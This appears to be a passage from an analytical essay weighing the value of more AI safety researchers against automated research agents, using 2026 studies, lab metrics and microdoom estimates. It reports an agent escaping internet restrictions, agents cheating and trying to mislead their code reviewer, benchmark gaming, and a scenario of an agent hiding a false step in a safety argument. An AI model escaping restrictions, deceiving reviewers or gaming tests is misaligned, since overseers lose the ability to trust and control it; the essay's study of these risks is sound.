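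The evidence that persuasion works is no better than the evidence that research does. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development, which safety advocates had wanted for years. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, but only because an agent had got past its internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape to the internet. Engineers fixed those flaws before training resumed on 1 October.

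## Do human numbers still matter if AI systems do the research?

The agents that searched OpenAI's systems for flaws were doing work that security researchers used to do. If agents can do alignment research too, recruiting people may matter much less. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested agents running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did well at one kind of research and badly at another.

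### Agents that repair misbehaving models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten common faults in language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. Others included deception, leaking private information, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The agents had to find a way to reduce each fault by retraining a small open model.

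Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one high-end chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to read.

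Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scored 50%. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a low score on any one benchmark sharply reduced the total. Scores of 50%, 50% and 0% would combine to zero, while three scores of 30% would combine to 30%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

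For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also held up on larger models and in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving in a multi-turn conversation.

Another trial was closer to what an AI company might want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it could keep adjusting its data to suit the same audit, while Anthropic's training had to deal with much more than the ten faults.

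### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen's team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

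The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks for general ability and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips they used for training. A researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

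Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score or having a chance to improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A fairer test would give a researcher two days, the same chips and the same leaderboard. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. They take the result as evidence for a division of labour: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

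The human and agent ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, the best human method and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' method also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everyone.

Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well whether they started from a researcher's proposal (30 runs) or chose their own direction (30 runs). But every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. When the team left out that survey in a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although this compares only one run with another. Agents seem to benefit from the ideas people have already published, even if they may not need a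 person to give them a new one.

### Faults that nobody can score

The agents succeeded on faults that people had already described and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They give eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up on, as an example they did not test. Researchers cannot score the honesty of the AI guarding the diamond if they cannot tell whether it is telling the truth.

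Even for well-known faults, the choice of benchmarks made a large difference. When a team of agents worked against only one test of hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, the method closed 2% of one gap and made the other 12% worse, so the agents had improved their score on the first test without fixing the fault. Using several benchmarks reduces this problem, but somebody has to notice that they are needed.

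New faults have no benchmarks. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a researcher can't test hundreds of repairs in 30 minutes each. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that AI systems will improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The team also didn't test whether its repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would probably do next.

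### The same model without a scoreboard

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was how language models take on different personas and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and separate credit for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

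The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first, but gave up on them too quickly. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper claiming that the kind of detector it was looking for offered no advantage. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. AI reviewers told both agents about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

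Chen's agents didn't need good judgement because they could see from the leaderboard what worked. An agent could try 150 methods and keep the best without knowing in advance which would succeed. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly, and they were often wrong.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, although it found better data. Newer models have come out since, so these results are a better guide to which parts of research are hard for agents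 than to how long those parts will stay hard.

### How much of its research Claude leads

A company's staff can hand over the parts of a study that agents do well, so the company doesn't need agents that can do the whole study. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

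Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Claude didn't work on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal records such as Slack messages. A model that overrates work like its own would raise the figure, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. The index also covers all of the company's research and development, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads.

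METR, an outside group, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. It put the range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

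Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest.

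### Buying research instead of hiring researchers

Some people conclude that the number of human researchers matters less, because anyone with enough money can buy research by paying for computing power. The prices give this view some support. The $80,000 that Arb allowed to fund a safety researcher for a year would buy 20,000 hours from Chen's agents, or ten years of full-time work, if somebody else paid for the chips used in experiments. Agents also need no visas, mentors or years of training, and a company can run thousands at once. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any moment in August.

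For tasks with good benchmarks, this argument is already fairly strong. If a newcomer planned to spend a year trying ways to make small models less sycophantic, agents could probably try most of them in a weekend. Agents are also taking over the repetition of published experiments, which has been useful work for beginners. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in a standard test in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

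More money doesn't yet buy more progress on open questions. Both of Kirgis's main runs ended with more than half of the money for the AI model unspent, although the agents had information about how much was left and instructions to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and still made no original contribution. Ten times the budget would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults.

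People building more powerful AI can also use AI as cheap research labour. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research done by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. But if companies increasingly use AI to do research, safety's share of the labour will depend on its share of the computing power, and safety could fall behind even at a company that doubled its number of safety researchers.

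Independent researchers may not be able to buy the best agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited what it could do in advanced AI research. This restriction makes it harder for outsiders to speed up dangerous work, but it also leaves them with weaker assistants than the company's own staff have.

### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

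Others conclude that people will matter more, because somebody has to set aims, check work that is hard to verify, and decide whether to trust the agents. Suppose a study takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for choosing the question and checking the results. If agents take over the 80 hours, the researcher can finish five studies in the time one used to take. An extra researcher then adds five times as much as before, provided there are enough chips and good questions. Once agents can do the other 20 hours of work as well as the researcher, an extra researcher adds almost nothing. The value of an extra researcher could therefore rise sharply for a few years and then collapse.

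People still need to set the aims, but that doesn't by itself justify a much larger field. Somebody had to choose Chen's ten faults and decide how to measure them, and the failure with a single benchmark shows how much depended on that choice. But once a few people have built a good set of benchmarks, any number of agents can use it. The field may need better people for this work more than it needs many people.

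AI agents produce more work, so more people are needed to check it. By June 2026, human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research can take even longer to check than code. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because they needed experts on each question who could spend days on a review.

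Companies are already automating much of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, then uses more AI to review them, and about 50 reach a person. At an hour per record, reading all 100,000 would take 2,500 full-time people, more than twice the higher estimates of the field's technical workforce, while reading 50 would take one person a little over a working week. The case for hiring many human checkers depends on how much the AI reviewers miss, which Anthropic's counts don't measure.

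Kirgis's results give mixed evidence on whether AI reviewers are good enough. The AI reviewers named many of the same faults as the experts, but made the serious ones hard to pick out among minor complaints and mostly graded the papers too generously. Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. If AI reviewers can learn to tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgements to train better research agents, and people would lose much of their advantage in both reviewing and doing research.

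Trust is a harder problem, because an agent may give wrong results on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the main cheating detector also ran on Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable agent might cheat more often and be caught less often.

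When people can't score a task, they would have to judge an agent's work by reading it. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that this makes automated research dangerous, because flawed human judgement can miss the errors it is supposed to catch. For example, an agent might produce a convincing argument that its successor is safe, with one false step that no reviewer understands well enough to question. A thousand more reviewers would help only if some of them could find that step. This favours recruiting a few more complexity theorists over many more people who can follow only the outline of such an argument.

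Outsiders also need to check the companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's research was accelerating. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's own work harder to check, but thought publishing the details could help others go faster. More of Anthropic's own agents couldn't have provided an independent opinion. A team that spends eleven weeks on each company can assess fewer than five a year, so this is one job where more people would clearly help.

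### When a recruit is worth most

In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when such work is most valuable. Research done close to a danger is usually better aimed, because people know more about the danger by then. But some work is more valuable when done early. Setting a field's direction is easier before many people have committed to another one, skills and new recruits remain useful for years afterwards, and research whose steps must be done in order needs an early start. Ord therefore favoured spending the following decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and doing more of the research on specific risks after that.

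That decade ended in 2024. If AI systems are about to take over the research, people still in training will miss the years when their research would have mattered most. The table shows how many years of research each of three recruits could do before AI systems take over.

| Time until AI systems take over the research | Ready now | Ready after six months | Ready after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
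| 2 years | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 years | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 20 years | 20 | 19.5 | 17 |

Three years of training might make someone a much better researcher than six months would. If it made them twice as productive, they would achieve far more in the twenty-year case, slightly less in the five-year case, and still nothing in the two-year case. Each year of work is probably also worth more when time is short, because the field will have done less in total before agents take over.

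Current forecasts differ enough to change which recruit looks best. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simply extending METR's trend would put AI systems that build their own successors less than a year away. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to continued progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In August, Kirgis and colleagues gave no date, though several of them think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon.

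Some recent predictions have been too cautious. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Before Kirgis's experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, but they didn't. The same group's median estimate of the agents' chance of writing an acceptable paper was 30%, and both papers failed, so the predictions weren't all too cautious.

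In a forum discussion of recruitment, one commenter guessed that about half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Another replied that newcomers can use those systems to learn faster, and no longer need five years of experience to be useful. Both could be right if research becomes mainly managing AI agents, because newcomers would become useful sooner but agents could also take over the management earlier.

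Someone choosing what to work on should therefore avoid problems that agents will probably solve for $4 an hour next year. It makes more sense to do work that is needed before anyone hands research over to agents, such as developing tests for faults that have no benchmark yet, or ways to catch an agent that hides its mistakes. Someone who can begin within a few months has a reasonable chance of finishing something useful even if the shorter forecasts are right. A student starting a three-year doctorate is mostly relying on the longer ones being right.

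## How much would one more researcher, or a thousand, lower the risk?

Some people have tried to estimate how much one new researcher would lower the risk. Their unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive.

In three simple models posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one more career in AI safety averts about 10, 49 or 286 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The person who built the models called them "extremely naive and simple". None of them uses measurements of what researchers have achieved, so the estimates differ because of the models' assumptions.

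### Three models and three answers

The first model gives every doubling of the field the same benefit. Let n be the present size of the field, N an ideal size, and A the amount by which the probability of catastrophe would fall if the field grew from nothing to N. A field of n people lowers the probability by

A · ln n / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person lowers it by about

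A / (n · ln N)

The modeller set A at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5. With 350 people in the field, the next one would lower the risk by 0.2/(350 × 11.5), or a little over 49 microdooms. With 1,100 people, McAleese's count for all of AI safety in 2025, the next one would lower it by about 16.

| Size of the field | One more person | A thousand more people |
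|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 microdooms | 2.3 percentage points |
| 1,100 | 15.8 microdooms | 1.1 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 8.7 microdooms | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.7 microdooms | 0.2 percentage points |

Any doubling lowers the probability by 1.2 percentage points, whether the field grows from 350 to 700 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

The second model assumes that a field of 350 people already lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of that effect. The mean person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median is only 31. The 90th percentile is 269, so more than nine in ten people fall below the mean.

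The third model is linear, meaning each newcomer lowers the probability by the same amount. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower it by 10 percentage points, then each newcomer would lower it by about 10 microdooms, and a thousand would lower it by about one percentage point.

### An average mistaken for a margin

The first two models' estimates differ by a factor of six because the first is what the next person adds (49 microdooms) and the second is an average per person (286). The models give almost the same value to the field as a whole. In the logarithmic model, 350 people lower the probability of catastrophe by 10.2 percentage points, and the second model assumes 10. Dividing the 10.2 points among 350 people gives an average of 291 microdooms each, close to the second model's 286.

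The commenter who found the same mistake in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggested spreading the field's chance of averting disaster over successive doublings of effort, with a 5 to 10% relative reduction in risk per doubling as one possibility. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, that comes to 1 to 2 percentage points per doubling, or 13 to 26 microdooms for the next person in a field of 1,100. This is close to the logarithmic model's 16 because the two make similar assumptions.

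A typical newcomer lowers the risk by even less. In the second model, the median person achieves about 11% of the mean. If newcomers vary as much, a mean of 16 microdooms implies a median of about 1.7.

### Why each doubling might do the same good

Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns rests on nobody knowing how hard the problem is.

In a simplified version of his argument, solving alignment might take anywhere from one person to 100,000, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Each range has a 20% chance, so growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000 raises its chance of being large enough by 20 percentage points. If a solution would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 points, that growth lowers it by 4 points. A doubling covers about 30% of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so it lowers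 the probability by 1.2 points, as in the model.

The answer changes for someone who is more certain about how many people alignment needs. A person who is sure that it needs between 500 and 5,000 would put all 20 points in that range, so the next researcher to join a field of 1,100 would lower the risk by 79 microdooms. If they were instead sure that it needs more than 10,000, they would say that the next researcher won't lower the risk at all unless the field is on its way to that size.

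The argument also fits total effort better than headcount, because if a problem takes 10,000 person-years, work done last year counts as much as work done next year. A field that reached 1,100 people by growing about a fifth each year has done roughly 6,000 person-years of work. If it stays at 1,100 and each doubling of total effort lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, how much a recruit adds depends on how long they can work before advanced AI arrives.

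| Time until advanced AI | Total effort by then | Value of one recruit who starts now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8,200 person-years | 4 microdooms |
| 5 years | 11,500 person-years | 8 microdooms |
| 20 years | 28,000 person-years | 12 microdooms |

The 2023 models don't account for time, so they overstate the value of a recruit if advanced AI is close. AI agents could lower that value further. If agents did as much useful alignment research as all the people in the field, total effort would grow faster and each person would add a smaller share of it. A recruit whose work makes the agents more useful would be the exception.

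### Which assumptions matter

The ideal size N makes surprisingly little difference. With a present field of 1,100, an ideal size of 10,000 gives 20 microdooms and an ideal size of 10 million gives 11. The present size n matters more, because doubling it halves the estimate.

The answer depends most on A, the amount by which an ideal workforce would lower the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and A is a guess. The modeller chose 20 percentage points after assuming that the probability is above 20%. If A were only 2 points, one more researcher would avert 1.6 microdooms instead of 16.

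The modeller concluded from his three results that one more safety professional averts at least one microdoom. With 1,100 people in the field, the logarithmic model supports this only if A is above about 1.3 percentage points. Someone who expects AI to remain under control anyway, or who thinks companies will ignore the research, can reasonably put A below that. The models also can't produce a negative answer, so they leave out the possibility that safety research makes dangerous AI arrive sooner.

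Choosing a value for A also means assuming how much existing researchers have already lowered the risk. On this curve, if 100,000 people would lower the probability by 20 percentage points, the first 1,100 have already lowered it by about 12, which nobody has shown. A reader who doubts the reduction has been that large would need a lower A, or a curve that starts more slowly and rises later.

The modeller also converted microdooms into money. If saving a life costs about $5,000, as it does at charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, one microdoom is worth $40 million, and a newcomer who averts 16 is worth $640 million. A commenter replied with Holden Karnofsky's 2011 argument, made while he worked at GiveWell, that expected-value estimates shouldn't be taken literally even when they are unbiased. GiveWell treats its own figures with caution even though health charities can check their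 estimates against how many people fall ill, so an estimate that nobody can check should be treated with much more caution.

Another commenter gave three reasons to expect a lower value. Most papers achieve little, somebody else would have produced many of the results a little later, and most research loses its influence soon after publication. If each of these halved the estimate, 16 microdooms would become 2.

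### Nearly hopeless, nearly safe, and in between

The logarithmic model also doesn't account for how likely success already is. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.5%, doubling the field could not lower it by 1.2 percentage points.

An S-shaped curve avoids this problem. When the situation is nearly hopeless, extra effort hardly raises the chance of success. In the middle it raises the chance a good deal, and when success is nearly certain there is little left to gain. One simple version supposes that effort multiplies the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If p is the chance of success, a small improvement in the odds raises it by an amount proportional to

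p · (1 − p)

This is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

Suppose that doubling the field improves the odds of success by 5%. If the chance of success is 50%, doubling the field raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.05:1, and the chance to 51.2%. The logarithmic model gives the same gain of 1.2 percentage points, but the same improvement in the odds raises the chance far less when it starts near 0% or 100%.

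| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | One more person in a field of 1,100 | A thousand more people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 microdooms | 0.09 percentage points |
| 50% | 16 microdooms | 1.1 percentage points |
| 98% | 1.3 microdooms | 0.09 percentage points |

Pessimists and optimists can therefore agree that another researcher hardly matters, for opposite reasons.

Two people who both put the chance of success at 50% can disagree about how much another researcher would help. One may think that success depends on many things that could go either way, which is the case in the middle row, so extra research has a good chance of changing the outcome. The other may think that alignment is either very easy or practically impossible, and not know which. In that case the true chance is near 98% or near 2%, and the next researcher would lower the risk by 1.3 microdooms, about a twelfth as much as in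 the middle row.

### Three views of where the world stands

In 2023, Karnofsky defended a position near the middle that he called "success without dignity", the idea that people might avoid an AI takeover despite handling the problem badly. He put the chance of this above 10%, even if the field stopped growing and nobody made a surprising discovery.

In his story, developers first build AI systems about as capable as people. Aligning these might be easy, because a model trained on human writing may already understand what its supervisors want and may need little further training to do it. Imperfect precautions could help, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, or attacking a model to expose its faults. If aligned systems then greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, people could use them to do more safety research, persuade governments of the danger, and stop anyone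 from releasing a more dangerous system.

Karnofsky considered three ways this could fail: AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, human-level systems might inevitably acquire dangerous goals of their own, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely. But if each had an independent 40% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all three would be only 22%, so his view is compatible with a high probability of catastrophe.

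He concluded that nothing guarantees success or failure, so every bit of alignment research, security and monitoring helps. He contrasted this with the belief that only a miracle can save humanity, which leads people to care only about buying time and finding brilliant thinkers. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the world is at the bottom of the curve. It is weaker evidence that the curve is steep, because a future decided by luck may depend little on the number of researchers.

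Karnofsky drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, who has since become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to stay under human control, place the world nearer the top. Others are optimistic because of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a 2025 essay whose title describes alignment as unsolved but "increasingly looking solvable". This optimism is compatible with recruiting more people, since researchers would still have to solve the problem.

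*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) seems at first to imply that more researchers would lower the risk very little. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that human values conflict and change, so developers have no single fixed target. Even with one, he thinks nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it in every situation. He cites a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given alignment property. Aligned systems may also do harm together. In one experiment he describes, organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed their ethical principles less well.

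These arguments are mostly about whether safety can be guaranteed, but a researcher can lower the risk without guaranteeing safety. The proof covers the worst case among all possible programs, while developers only need to check the ones they build. Großmann himself accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that alignment research is valuable because it shows how models fail.

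His argument about rare failures is more damaging to the case for recruitment. A system that fails once in a million uses will still fail often if people use it millions of times. Suppose any serious failure would cause a catastrophe, failures happen independently, and better research halves their number.

| Serious failures expected | Probability of catastrophe | After researchers halve the failures |
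|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

In the top row, halving the failures achieves almost nothing, though it would be an excellent result for any research field. Großmann would rather see society invest now in resilience, so that institutions can absorb failures. This would change the table's assumption that a single failure is enough. It would also make alignment research worth more, because the failures researchers didn't prevent would do less harm.

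### Where experts put the probability

Experts' estimates of the risk roughly indicate where they would place the world on the curve. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), its fourth survey dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. Respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Only 10% of those invited replied, which left 1,580 people after screening, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

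Safety researchers who speak publicly often give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. In Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about one half. Neel Nanda says at least 10%. He and Irving were speaking in a series of interviews whose producers admit that they chose an unrepresentative group. Forecasters have been much less worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

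| Estimate | Probability of the bad outcome | Value of the next researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 3% | 1.9 microdooms |
| AI researchers in 2024, median | 10% | 5.8 microdooms |
| AI researchers in 2024, mean | 18% | 9.4 microdooms |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | 16 microdooms |

The last column still assumes that doubling the field improves the odds of success by 5%, and the four estimates cover somewhat different outcomes and periods. Even so, a seventeenfold difference in the estimated danger leads to only an eightfold difference in how much the next researcher would lower the risk. The assumed 5% matters just as much, and none of the four estimates is evidence about whether that figure is right.

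### What experts say about research itself

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closest to asking this question directly. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss is because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

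In a note to the first question, Bensinger said "enough" might mean ten thousand excellent, well-organised researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrives, or 2 million person-years. If the field had done about 1,500 person-years by 2021, reaching 2 million would take between ten and eleven doublings. Spreading the median answer of 20% evenly across them gives almost 2 percentage points per doubling, somewhat more than in the logarithmic model.

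The comparison overstates what ordinary recruitment would achieve. One respondent pointed out that a civilisation able to do all that research first must also be willing to delay AI, and that this patience would remove most of the risk. Another would have been more optimistic if the researchers built the first advanced system themselves instead of giving a blueprint to people who might not follow it. A third answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because a huge research effort seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Individual answers to the first question ranged from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of researchers at the main organisations to give more than 10%, but only 11 of the 19 in that group did.

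People in the wider field of AI want more safety research but are less sure about alignment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts in autumn 2023, with a 15% response rate. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about priorities, 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. But the survey defined this research broadly, including policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret.

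Other respondents read a short version of the alignment problem, based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. They may have doubted that anyone could make much progress yet, or they may have known little about the subject. In a separate survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation.

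Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if its main inputs had been halved, one at a time. Respondents thought that halving researcher effort would have slowed progress less than halving the fall in the cost of computing. If safety research works the same way, doubling the number of researchers may do less than the headcount models imply. But the question was about making AI more capable, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood it.

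*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, collected in spring 2024, mostly through a post on LessWrong. Most disagreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment, and they also doubted that existing work covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio, which ran the survey and pursues neglected approaches, took the result as support for those approaches. The company may be right, but disagreement that research is on track doesn't show whether more researchers would help, since someone who thinks alignment is hopeless and someone who thinks another thousand people would solve it would both disagree.

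In a more recent study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years, first assuming no further precautions and then assuming practical ones. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions, but only 5 with them. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. For dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and misaligned systems, the average estimate was 21.5% without precautions and still above 10% with them. The experts therefore expected precautions to lower this risk by less than 11.5 percentage points on average, and those precautions include much more than research.

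All of these answers are sensitive to who is asked and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that participants in such surveys may be unusually optimistic about AI's potential, and that different wordings produce very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked the question. AI experts' answers probably vary less, but a shift of even one order of magnitude would turn 16 microdooms into 1.6 or 160.

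A survey could ask one group to estimate the risk in a future with 1,000 safety researchers and another group to estimate it with 2,000, then compare the answers. But answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on the main extinction question in 2023. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 points, the survey would need about 5,800 people in each group, more than four times as many as answered that question. Asking each person about both futures would take far fewer people, but most of them would have to guess the difference, much as the modeller guessed A.
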